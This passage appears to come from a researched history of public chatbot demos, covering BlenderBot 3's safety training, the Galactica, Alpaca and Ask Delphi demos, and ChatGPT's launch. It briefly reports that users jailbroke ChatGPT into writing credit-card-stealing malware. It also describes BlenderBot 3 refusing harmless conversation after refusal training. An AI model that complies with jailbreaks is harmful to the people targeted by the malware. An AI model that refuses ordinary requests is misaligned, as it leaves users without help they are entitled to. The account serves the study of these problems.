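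The developers add this loss, multiplied by a weight α, to the ordinary loss on the good replies. A larger α makes the bad examples count more. The method treats every token in a bad reply the same way, including harmless ones such as "try" and "an", and relies on the good replies to keep those words in use. It also depends on the model already having a reasonable alternative among its top choices, and if "walnut" comes second, the method may well promote it.

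Developers can repeat the process by having the trained model write new replies, labelling them with a classifier or reward model, and training again on the larger collection. Adolphs and colleagues tried this on a small chatbot that had given safe replies to toxic messages 59.4% of the time. One round raised this to 94.5%, and repeated rounds raised it to 99.9%. The same classifier labelled the training examples and graded the final replies, which would normally make the scores suspect, but the method also performed strongly when tested with an independent detector.

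### How much the conversations helped

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the demo's data on a small version of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion weights. They used the reward model to grade the replies. They also calculated an F1 score, from 0 to 100, for how closely the wording matched replies that members of the laboratory had written.

| What the small model trained on | Replies the reward model rated good | Match with expert replies (F1) |
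|---|---|---|
| No demo data | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All visitors' messages, as examples to imitate | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All of the bot's messages, as examples to imitate | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Bot messages that visitors rated, good and bad | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Bot messages labelled by a reward model trained on visitors' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Bot messages labelled good by the main reward model | 90.3% | 16.6 |
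| Bot messages labelled good or bad by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training the bot to imitate visitors, which was how Jabberwacky and Cleverbot learned, made it worse. Using the visitors' ratings directly helped little because there were so few of them. Using a reward model to label the remaining messages improved the bot much more, and even a reward model trained only on free ratings produced most of that improvement. The effect of the Cringe loss, which learns from bad messages as well as good ones, appears mainly in the second column of figures. In the first round, it added just 0.1 points as graded by the reward model.

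For the full-sized model, with 175 billion weights, Xu and colleagues instead had crowdworkers judge replies in 213 conversations that the reward model had never seen. The crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original BlenderBot 3's replies good. After one, two and three rounds of training, the figure was 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4%. The improvement can't all be attributed to the Cringe loss, because the developers also made other changes. For example, they corrected capitalization in the training text, and when they found that the reward model missed some faults, they added rules to catch repeated phrases and poor punctuation.

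The researchers also put the new model on the public page. In 957 conversations, visitors liked 3.5% of its messages and disliked 1.4%, compared with 2.1% and 1.6% for the old model. Ratings this sparse are weak evidence on their own, but the crowdworkers also judged the new model better. Neither test shows how the new model behaved under attack, because the researchers had deemed all of the 213 conversations safe.

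### Teaching the bot when to refuse

The demo's data made the largest difference to the safety classifier, at least as measured by F1 score. This score combines the share of unsafe messages the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Retraining on labelled examples from the demo raised the classifier's score on demo messages from 51.4 to 98.4.

The comparison is unfair to the original classifier because it had been in use throughout the demo. Whenever it caught an unsafe reply, the visitor saw a change of subject instead, so the unsafe replies left in the data were the ones it had missed. The new classifier would also do badly if it were tested on its own misses after a few months in service. Retraining made the classifier better at recognizing what BlenderBot 3's visitors did, but its score on an older set of messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier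 fell from 86.2 to 78.7.

Xu and colleagues also wanted the model itself to write safer replies, so that it wouldn't rely only on a classifier to catch unsafe ones. Training it toward a higher reward did not achieve this. In the most hostile conversations, the share of the small model's replies that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after the training. The researchers suggest that this happened because the reward model scored many qualities besides safety, and because the good examples probably included some unsafe replies.

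The researchers then returned to the approach Meta had dropped after BlenderBot 2 and trained refusals into the model. Using the Cringe loss on unsafe replies did not work by itself, because the model learned what to avoid but not what to say instead, and it often became incoherent. So they replaced each unsafe reply in the training data with a refusal, at first always the same one, which called the subject sensitive and suggested a different subject. With this change, 99.4% of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe. But the model had seen the refusal so often in training that it also used it when nothing was wrong, which spoiled ordinary conversation. The reward model rated only 39.7% of its replies good.

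Refusals that named the subject and varied in wording brought the score back up to 87.7%. Finally, the researchers taught the model when not to refuse by adding harmless conversations in which a refusal was the bad reply and using the Cringe loss to discourage it. The model then matched the 90.4% it had scored before any safety training, and the retrained classifier labeled 99.6% of its replies in the most hostile conversations as safe.

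## Why were Galactica and Alpaca taken offline within days?

Meta closed its Galactica demo in November 2022 after about two days, and Stanford University closed its chatbot Alpaca in March 2023 after eight. Three months before Galactica, Meta had kept another demo, BlenderBot 3, online through a weekend of bad press. All three systems produced false or offensive text, and their developers had known beforehand that this could happen, so these faults alone can't explain why only BlenderBot 3 stayed online.

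### What Meta promised scientists

Meta AI built Galactica, a language model for science, through a project called Papers with Code. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe five versions in *Galactica*, with between 125 million and 120 billion weights. They trained the model on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1% came from the general web. They hoped that a small, carefully chosen collection would serve science better than the huge unfiltered ones used to train other models.

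Galactica's developers marked every citation in the training text so that the model could learn to predict which paper an author would cite at a given point. But Galactica generated the title of a cited paper one token at a time, like any other text, so it could produce the title of a paper that didn't exist.

Meta said at launch that Galactica could summarize academic papers, solve maths problems, write wiki articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model just three days after launch*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further, tweeting that Galactica would take some text and "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (tweet reproduced in the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, 2022).

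Visitors soon asked Galactica for harmful content. Tristan Greene, a reporter, got research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, wiki entries on the benefits of suicide and of being white, and incorrect instructions for making napalm, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reports that the computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". Presumably a filter blocked those words, which would have made the demo useless to anyone studying AIDS.

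Meta opened the Galactica demo on Tuesday 15 November and took it down early on Thursday 17 November. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, gives the duration as two days. The headline of *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) gives three, which is also correct if both the first and last dates are included. Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", but gave no reason. LeCun responded more sharply: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

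### What Meta had tested

Taylor and colleagues ran many tests before the launch, and Galactica did well on several. In one, they gave it the names of 434 popular equations and asked for the formulas. The largest version got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. This was a good result for a research paper, but it meant that visitors who had read LeCun's tweet were using a model that got almost a third of well-known equations wrong.

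Galactica's citations were also unreliable. The Decoder's *Galactica is an open source language model for scientific progress* gives their accuracy as 36.6% to 69.1%, depending on the test, with a bias toward well-known papers. Even at 69.1%, a draft with ten citations would have only about a 2.5% chance of getting them all right, if the errors were independent. Some errors would do no harm, since several papers can often support the same point.

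The researchers used standard benchmarks to look for harmful output. One contains pairs of sentences and measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of the two, so an unbiased model would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5% and GPT-3 67.2%. In another test, Galactica continued 5,000 prompts, some of them toxic, and a classifier rated its continuations much less toxic than those of the other models. But each continuation was only 20 tokens long, and an article recommending crushed glass can be dangerous without containing offensive language. A low toxicity score therefore gave little assurance that Galactica wouldn't produce the kind of text that Greene obtained.

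The most relevant warning was Galactica's score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, an earlier Meta model. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the score was still low.

The Galactica paper's account of its safety tests includes no red teaming and no public trial, although Meta had run a small public trial before launching BlenderBot 3. The paper says that language models need a way to check that their output is factual, and lists developing one as future work that is "critical for production applications". Meta could fairly answer that a demo is not a production application, and LeCun soon made much the same defence.

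### The dispute over fluent false science

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, feared that Galactica would produce papers that looked authoritative but were badly wrong. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called its output "alarmingly plausible nonsense" and worried about the burden on peer review. Their concern makes sense because a model can write a false paper in seconds, while a reviewer may need hours to find its errors. On this view, the harm comes from the fluency, because readers tend to take fluent scientific prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

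LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo and no replacement for a scientist's own thinking. He compared it to a driving assistant in a car, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Ng reports that he also pointed out that the widespread misuse of language models people had long predicted largely hadn't happened.

LeCun had a point about Greene's examples, which show what the model would write for someone looking for trouble but are weak evidence of how well it served a scientist with an ordinary question. But in Meta's own tests, the model often failed on ordinary questions too. The comparison with a driving assistant also fits some users better than others. A physicist who asks for a familiar equation will notice a wrong sign, much as a driver notices a car drifting out of its lane, but a biologist who needs the same equation for the first time probably won't.

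Ng thought the researchers deserved respect and much less vitriol, but that Meta should have assessed the likely benefits and harms more thoroughly before releasing the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He attributed the model's invented facts, which developers call hallucinations, to training that rewards likely text, since an invented fact can be just as likely as a true one. Carefully selecting the training papers doesn't remove hallucinations, because the model can still combine pieces of true papers into a false one.

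In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) raise a concern that better fact-checking would not resolve. They treat science as an assemblage, a system in which people and machines think together, so that changing one part can redirect the whole. A model that decides which papers a scientist sees, and in what order, could steer research without stating anything false. They fear that too much control over information would leave less room for lucky discoveries. Galactica's bias toward well-known papers is a small example, since a scientist who relied on its suggestions would come across fewer obscure ones. Their argument concerns the long-term use of such tools, however, so a two-day demo can't test it.

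### The page closed and the model stayed

When a laboratory closes a demo, it switches off the web page, and people without the skill or equipment to run the model themselves lose access. To withdraw the model, the laboratory would also have to stop distributing the weights.

Meta closed the Galactica demo but did not withdraw the model. Papers with Code said the models remained available to researchers, and Snoswell and Burgess noted twelve days later that anyone could still use the code. The following April, *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* included results from the 30-billion-parameter version, which its researchers had run themselves.

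Joelle Pineau, who had defended the BlenderBot 3 demo, later told VentureBeat that Meta had closed the page "to make sure that people were not misled into using it" (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023). Closing it did protect casual visitors, who were the most easily misled. It did much less to prevent deliberate fakery, because someone producing false papers in bulk would prefer a private copy of the model to a filtered public page. Meta also gave up its best way of seeing how people used Galactica.

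Pineau described the launch as low-key and said people had wrongly expected a product that would write their papers. LeCun had encouraged that expectation by telling the public that Galactica would generate papers. Pineau accepted that Meta had misjudged, that it should have supplied a guide to responsible use, and that today it would "manage the release".

When Meta released its next language model, LLaMA, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. LeCun blamed this on the reaction to Galactica, saying that people "threw vitriol at our face". About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan.

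### Alpaca's eight days

Researchers at Stanford used LLaMA to make Alpaca, a cheap model that universities could study (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then gave samples of these to an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 similar ones for less than $500. They fine-tuned the LLaMA version with 7 billion weights on the new examples, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

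Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of the OpenAI model without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result was surprising for such a small model, but with 179 comparisons the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The questions covered tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, so the score is also of little use for judging safety.

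The researchers opened a public demo of Alpaca on 13 March 2023. They acknowledged that it was not ready for general use because they had not designed adequate safety measures, and that it often made things up, even compared with the OpenAI model. In one example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. They limited the demo to non-commercial use, ran its replies through OpenAI's content filter, and added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets others detect text from the model. They also asked visitors to flag new kinds of failure.

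They closed the page on 21 March, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), which describes the eight days as less than a week. In a note on the project page, they cited "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". Training Alpaca was a one-time expense of under $600, but every reply took processor time, so the bill for the free demo grew with its popularity. They were vaguer about the filters, and Gizmodo noted that nobody had said exactly what went wrong. The headline of AI Business' *That Was Fast* (2023) said Stanford had pulled the demo "for Hallucinating", but the researchers' note doesn't mention hallucination, and a filter for harmful content would not be expected to stop a wrong answer about Tanzania.

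At launch, Taori and colleagues had wanted visitors to expose "unexpected capabilities and failures" that would guide later tests. In their closing note, they wrote instead that the original goal had been to share their research in an accessible way, and that they had mostly achieved it. They didn't say how many failures visitors had flagged or what the team had learned from them.

The training examples and code stayed public, and the researchers had planned to release Alpaca's weights once they had guidance from Meta. Even without those weights, anyone with a copy of LLaMA could make a similar model for less than $100, because Stanford had already paid for the examples. The researchers had foreseen that such a copy would have neither the filter nor the watermark. Closing the page saved Stanford money and stopped it from serving harmful replies itself, but removed the one version of Alpaca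 that had these safeguards.

### Ask Delphi stayed open and changed

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, responded differently when its own demo went wrong. It opened Ask Delphi on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021), although AI2's newsletter (2021) gave the release date as November. Visitors described a situation and the model, Delphi, judged it. Its developers had trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from American crowdworkers. For example, it called helping a friend good, but helping a friend spread fake news bad.

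AI2 intended its Delphi page mainly for researchers, but the public sent it 3 million different queries within a few weeks, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*. Delphi agreed with human judges 92.1% of the time in the laboratory but only a little over 80% of the time on the public's questions, so its error rate more than doubled. If that higher error rate held for all 3 million queries, nearly 600,000 got a bad answer.

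Visitors found that Delphi rated genocide as wrong but as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". It also rated $15 million as a fine amount to spend on Christmas presents for one's children, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money can't buy you morality*, by the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan. Allen and Karlan thought anyone who remembered Tay should have expected hostile visitors, but Delphi's researchers admitted that the extent of the hostility surprised them.

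AI2 kept the Delphi page online. Within days it added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it added three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking a question. It also changed the wording of answers from "Delphi says" to "Delphi speculates". The developers added filters, and the institute revised its review process for future public demos.

The hostile questions turned out to be useful. Visitors had sent more than four million queries by July 2022, when the developers revised *Delphi* (2021), their paper on the system. The developers selected 78,131 of these queries, had crowdworkers supply judgements, and trained a new version, Delphi+, which they put on the public page. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions for bias on 8,094 statements, made by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. The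 share of wrong answers fell from 1.3% with Delphi (about 105 statements) to 0.7% with Delphi+ (about 55). The new training data concentrated on questions about such groups, so the test can't show whether Delphi+ improved as much on everything else.

Some critics objected to the idea of Delphi itself, which retraining could not have fixed. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) disputes the developers' claim that Delphi only describes what people think, arguing that a system which returns a verdict on any situation is telling people what is right, and that an average of many opinions can't replace debate. The researcher Mike Cook, quoted in Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist*, was blunter, saying "there's no possible 'working' version of this".

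### Why did only some of the demos close?

| Demo | What the laboratory offered | Warnings | What happened to the page | What else was public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Delphi, October 2021 | Moral judgements on any situation | Strengthened after launch | AI2 amended it and still ran it in July 2022 | Code, models and data, by 2025 |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | A chatbot that would learn from conversations | Required before chatting | Meta kept it open for months | Smaller versions to download, the largest on request |
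| Galactica, November 2022 | Papers, wiki articles and solved problems | No guide to responsible use | Meta closed it after two days | Code and models |
| Alpaca, March 2023 | A cheap model for academic study | Prominent from the start | Stanford closed it after eight days | Training examples and code |

Meta's overpromising, the usual explanation for Galactica's closure, probably made the reaction worse, since a visitor who expects a finished paper will be angrier about a false reference than one who expects an experiment. But overpromising does not explain why some demos closed and others stayed open. Ask Delphi also began with a bold claim and stayed online, while Alpaca's developers claimed little and closed it anyway. Clear warnings do not explain the difference either, because BlenderBot 3 and Alpaca both had them from the first day and only BlenderBot 3 stayed open.

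Galactica's audience was also more expert than most. Scientists could spot errors in their own fields within minutes, and false papers threatened their journals. Their expertise may explain why the criticism came so fast, but not why Meta gave in to it, since professional philosophers criticized Delphi just as severely and AI2 kept it running.

Alpaca's developers said cost was a factor in taking it offline, but cost is unlikely to be why Meta closed the Galactica demo. Meta was still running its BlenderBot 3 demo at the time, and the full BlenderBot 3 model had 175 billion weights, compared with at most 120 billion for Galactica.

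Meta's reputation can't by itself explain why the company closed Galactica but kept an earlier demo online, although a second scandal in three months may have been harder to bear than the first. Ng suspected that distrust of Meta accounted for part of the anger, and noted that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and little criticism. He thought it reasonable to hold a large company to a higher standard. Meta's reputation might help explain why Galactica fared worse than Ask Delphi.

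The explanation that best fits all four cases is that laboratories kept a demo open when they still had a use for what visitors typed. Meta had planned from the start to train BlenderBot 3 on its conversations, and AI2 retrained Delphi on the public's questions. Taylor and colleagues listed future work for Galactica on images, longer documents and fact-checking, none of which depended on visitors' prompts. Stanford had asked visitors to flag Alpaca's failures, but by the time it closed the demo, it considered the demo's purpose mostly fulfilled.

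Even this explanation may reverse cause and effect, because AI2 may have found a use for the questions after keeping the page open and collecting so many. With four demos and at least six possible causes, some pattern was almost bound to fit, and the laboratories have published little about how they decided whether to keep the demos open. A better test would compare several demos that differed in only one respect, such as the same model with and without a feedback button. The closest thing to a further test came two weeks after Galactica closed, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and kept it open even though it also invented facts.

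## How did ChatGPT turn the research preview into a product launch?

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta closed its Galactica demo. On launch day, someone asked ChatGPT for a nonfiction-style story about the health benefits of crushed glass, a subject on which Galactica had already produced embarrassing output, and flagged the reply as harmful. VentureBeat reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus responded, "Who needs Galactica when have ChatGPT?" OpenAI kept the demo open and was selling subscriptions nine weeks after launch.

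OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as research. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it an "early demo" and "very much a research release" in launch-day posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) later quoted. Internally it was a "low-key research preview", and OpenAI told staff not to describe it as a product launch, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*.

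### A model that programmers already had

The technology behind ChatGPT was already months old at launch. OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from GPT-3.5, a family of models that finished training in early 2022. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said programmers had been using the same basic models through the API for almost a year. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said in the same article that the new model scored about the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks but was easier to use.

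The idea for the interface came from WebGPT, a 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). The team put a similar conversational interface on GPT-3.5 and added conversations to its training. In its launch post, OpenAI compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow single instructions. Both were asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT said that Columbus had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the visit.

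Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes in an interview quoted by Willison. That autumn OpenAI shelved the chatbot in favour of tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November when staff didn't take to those tools. Some employees wanted to wait for GPT-4, a stronger model then in development, especially after Galactica failed. Schulman and Altman argued for an early release. According to Business Insider, Brockman later wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4.

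OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hurry. According to the Atlantic, Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI, so the release had both business and research aims from the start.

### Fifty testers and two weeks

The team first shared the prototype with about 50 friends and relatives. Nick Turley, the head of product, emailed each of them daily. One team member recalled that about a tenth of the group, or five people, used it every day. Two of the testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took such heavy use as a sign of the chatbot's potential, but at the time, the less frequent use by the other 45 or so seemed to suggest that most people could do without it.

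Schulman made the final decision with about two weeks left in November. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Most of the system was ready, but nobody had tested its security weaknesses, so the team spent much of those two weeks red teaming it. Leike told Heaven that everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model, and that outside groups did the same. Trusted users with early access also sent feedback.

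OpenAI decided it could release ChatGPT if the chatbot was more truthful and safer than models already in use. Schulman's biggest worry was that ChatGPT made things up, but InstructGPT and other existing models did too. OpenAI's "limited evaluations", as Schulman called them, suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat better. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that testers had found unwanted replies, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced.

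This reasoning works for a single reply, since a visitor who gets an answer from ChatGPT is no worse off than one who gets a similar answer from GPT-3.5. It works less well for a whole launch, because total harm also depends on how many people use the system. If one conversation in 10,000 ends in a harmful answer and each person has one conversation, 50,000 people would get five harmful answers, while 30 million, The Verge's figure for ChatGPT's users after two months, would get 3,000.

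The kind of user changed as well. Programmers who call a model through an API generally know that it makes mistakes, and they can add checks before customers see the output. Two years later, Turley said that early adopters had been comfortable double-checking ChatGPT's answers, but that most people are not engineers and should be able to rely on it like any other tool. He said "we're not there yet".

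Doubts lasted until the night before the launch. On a podcast that OpenAI (2025) produced, the company's research chief, Mark Chen, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen told the story to show how quickly people who build models stop noticing what is impressive about them. The result was also weak evidence of a problem with accuracy, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

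Some people who might have objected to the decision did not know about it. Another Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2023), reported that many employees who had not worked on ChatGPT, including some in safety roles, did not realize it had gone live. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, said the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did do safety work, in which Leike and Agarwal both took part, but these accounts suggest that it considered the launch too minor to need wider review. That was reasonable only if few people were going to use ChatGPT.

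OpenAI staff expected few people to try ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported that the highest guess in a staff betting pool on how many people would try it in its first week was 100,000. The Verge described a poll on the company's messaging system in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. The accounts differ on the highest guess, perhaps because they describe separate polls. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

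Users in Japan crashed ChatGPT within hours, while the researchers slept, and OpenAI ran out of processors and database connections. Turley said on the podcast that nothing was really set up to run a product. Visitors who could not get in saw a notice with a poem about the outage, which Turley thought an earlier model had written. He said the label had meant to the team that "this is a research preview. No guarantees. Maybe it goes down", but that this no longer felt good enough once people depended on ChatGPT.

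### What OpenAI asked of users and did with their answers

New users clicked through notices before they could chat. Screenshots in *Appendix 2*, a journal supplement on ChatGPT's disclaimers, show that OpenAI described the page as "a free research preview" meant to gather outside feedback and make its systems safer. The company warned that replies might be wrong, misleading or offensive and were not intended as advice. It also told users that its AI trainers might review their conversations, and asked them not to share sensitive information.

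Users could rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, add a comment, and tick boxes to say whether the reply was harmful, untrue or unhelpful. They could also ask for a second reply and mark it as better than the first, worse or the same. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) studied these features as they stood in May 2023. Comparisons between two replies are especially useful for training because reward models usually learn from them, whereas developers learn from a thumbs-down only that something was wrong.

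In December 2022, OpenAI tested a daily message limit, and users in the trial could extend their access by giving feedback, according to release notes reproduced in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023). This probably increased the number of ratings but lowered their quality, since users who wanted more messages had a reason to give feedback even if they put no thought into it. They still asked questions of their own choosing, but rating responses in return for access made their feedback a little more like a paid crowdworker's.

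OpenAI had asked above all for harmful replies that came up in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", but Agarwal said that many of the worst examples in the first weeks were jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules. Users got ChatGPT to write malware for stealing credit card numbers, for example. Some jailbreaks spread on Twitter, and people quietly reported others to the company. The team reviewed the worst cases and discussed how to fix each one.

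OpenAI then added the jailbreaks to its training and test data. It also had one chatbot write attacks while another tried to resist them, and trained ChatGPT on the attacks that worked. Leike expected this to make jailbreaking much harder but was not sure it would ever stop it. A model trained this way can learn to resist the particular prompts in its training without resisting new ones, so a fair test needs attacks the model has never seen.

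Ordinary users' complaints led to changes too. OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 15 December to make it less likely to refuse questions, and twice in January to make it more factual. In January it also added a button for stopping a reply midway, crediting users' feedback. Another early change, also in response to complaints, was to shorten ChatGPT's long-winded answers. The release notes are good evidence that users' feedback influenced the design of the page, but weaker evidence that it made the answers more factual, because OpenAI included no measurements.

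User data had a larger effect on the next model, GPT-4. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI combined replies that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue with comparisons labelled for the purpose, and used both to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the main source of prompts for training GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests was what people had typed into the company's live services, used with their consent.

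In that training, software and human reviewers first sorted the prompts by subject. GPT-4 replied to each prompt, and a second copy of GPT-4 used a list of written rules to classify the reply, for example as a refusal in the style OpenAI wanted, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. The training rewarded refusals of harmful prompts and answers to prompts known to be safe.

To teach the difference between harmful and harmless requests, OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful ones to be harmless but look as similar as possible. For example, a request for a phishing email might become a request for a notice that teaches staff to spot one. Xu and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with BlenderBot 3, which learned to refuse so readily that it also refused ordinary conversation.

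GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The public's messages were only part of the reason, because OpenAI also used prompts from red teamers, prompts written by models, and rankings from paid workers who tried to get around the rules.

The feedback buttons limited what users could tell OpenAI. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people who had used ChatGPT, most of them young and 63% of them men. They recruited through technical forums and a paid survey site, so the sample is a poor guide to users in general. They conclude that the feedback features encourage quick, individual comments on how well a reply performed, and discourage users from discussing anything with each other or with OpenAI. For example, many schools banned ChatGPT within weeks over cheating, but a teacher could not use the buttons to object to it writing pupils' essays, although she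 could mark an essay as unhelpful.

### Google's waiting list and the chatbots of 2023

Google had been far more careful with its own conversational model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). It announced LaMDA in 2021 but did not open it to the public. In May 2022 it announced AI Test Kitchen, an app in which people could try LaMDA and comment on it. Google (2022) wrote that it felt "a great responsibility to get this right".

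People had to register and wait for access to Google's AI Test Kitchen. Small groups of Android users in the United States got in first, in August 2022, according to Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen* (2022). The app limited them to three demos, listed in 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* (2022). In one, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to explore it in the imagination. In another, LaMDA broke a goal into lists of smaller tasks. The last was a conversation about dogs. Testers rated replies as nice, offensive, off-topic or untrue, and Google did not link the data to their accounts, Android Police reported.

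AI Test Kitchen was a better-controlled experiment than ChatGPT. With three set tasks, Google could define a good reply in advance, and a bad one would reach few people. But Google learned little about anything else. Users waited weeks for access, and their conversations about dogs couldn't show how the chatbot would handle medical or tax questions. DeepMind, Google's sister company, was even more cautious. It trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback and internet access but decided not to release it for security reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

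ChatGPT raised the competitive risk of being cautious. The Verge reported that Google treated it as a "code red" threat. In 2023 Google released Bard, a general chatbot that it labelled an experiment. People could use Bard in a web browser, and its feedback buttons resembled ChatGPT's. The word "experiment" would have suited the dogs demo at least as well. The main change was that Google now had a rival whose chatbot millions of people were already using, and it could not compete with that by offering a short list of set tasks.

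Microsoft, which had withdrawn Tay after 16 hours, added a chatbot called Bing Chat to its search engine early the same year. OpenAI said Bing Chat ran on one of OpenAI's "next-generation models", which Microsoft had customized for search. Agarwal told Heaven that a single false statement had become a serious matter for both Google and Microsoft because people expected their chatbots to work as search engines. Users are less likely to forgive a wrong answer from a search engine than from a chatbot that a company calls an experiment.

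OpenAI had tried to avoid setting off a race of this kind. In the GPT-4 report, it described "acceleration risk", in which competition between developers lowers safety standards. It hired forecasters, who predicted that launching GPT-4 six months later and with less publicity would reduce this risk. But OpenAI added that, judging by recent launches, a quiet announcement may do little to reduce it when a system offers the public something new and easy to use. OpenAI was presumably thinking mainly of ChatGPT, which it had announced with a blog post and a few tweets.

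### When the preview acquired a price

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) announced a $20-a-month subscription on 1 February. Subscribers got access to ChatGPT even at busy times, faster replies and early access to new features. The company called the plan a pilot and kept the free version, saying that subscriptions would help pay for it. It also wrote of the research preview in the past tense, as something it had launched to learn. It was now selling the reliability that, in Turley's account, people were not meant to expect from something labelled a "research preview".

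OpenAI wrote in its launch post that ChatGPT was free "during the research preview", which suggested that the preview would end and that the company might then start charging. By March 2023 OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft and an alliance with the consulting firm Bain, which planned to use OpenAI's models in marketing for clients such as Coca-Cola. OpenAI's Agarwal told Heaven that "ChatGPT is a product now", while Leike, a colleague, stressed in the same set of interviews that it was "not a finished product".

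ChatGPT was both a research preview and a product launch. The "research preview" label is hard to interpret when a product's makers call it unfinished. Comparing OpenAI's earlier and later terms makes the change from preview to product easier to see.

| Offer | Who could use it first | What the company said to expect | What happened to conversations or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Test Kitchen, August 2022 | Small groups from a waiting list | Experimental demos on set subjects | Google used ratings to improve its AI, without linking them to accounts |
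| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The public, free | Possible errors and offensive replies; no advice | OpenAI's trainers might review them |
| ChatGPT Plus, February 2023 | Subscribers, at $20 a month | Access at busy times and faster replies | From April 2023, users could keep new conversations out of training by turning off their history |
| Astra, 2026 | A limited set of organizations | Extra monitoring that might pause a conversation | OpenAI's general terms exclude business accounts from training and include personal ones unless the user opts out |

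The main evidence that "research preview" meant research is how unprepared OpenAI was. A company planning a major product would have bought enough server capacity and avoided the week before a holiday, and Turley said he would certainly have done so had he known. The team expected people to want saved conversation history but launched ChatGPT without it to get feedback quickly. OpenAI also used the feedback as it had said it would, fixing faults that users reported and using their messages to train the next model.

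But Altman also wanted to beat a competitor, and much of what the team hoped to learn was what any company wants to know about its customers. Turley planned to come back after the holiday and "see what people want out of an AI assistant". A warning that the system might be wrong, offensive or unavailable also protects a company whether or not it is doing research. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company as it was by then, so his complaint is better evidence of where the preview led than of why OpenAI opened it.

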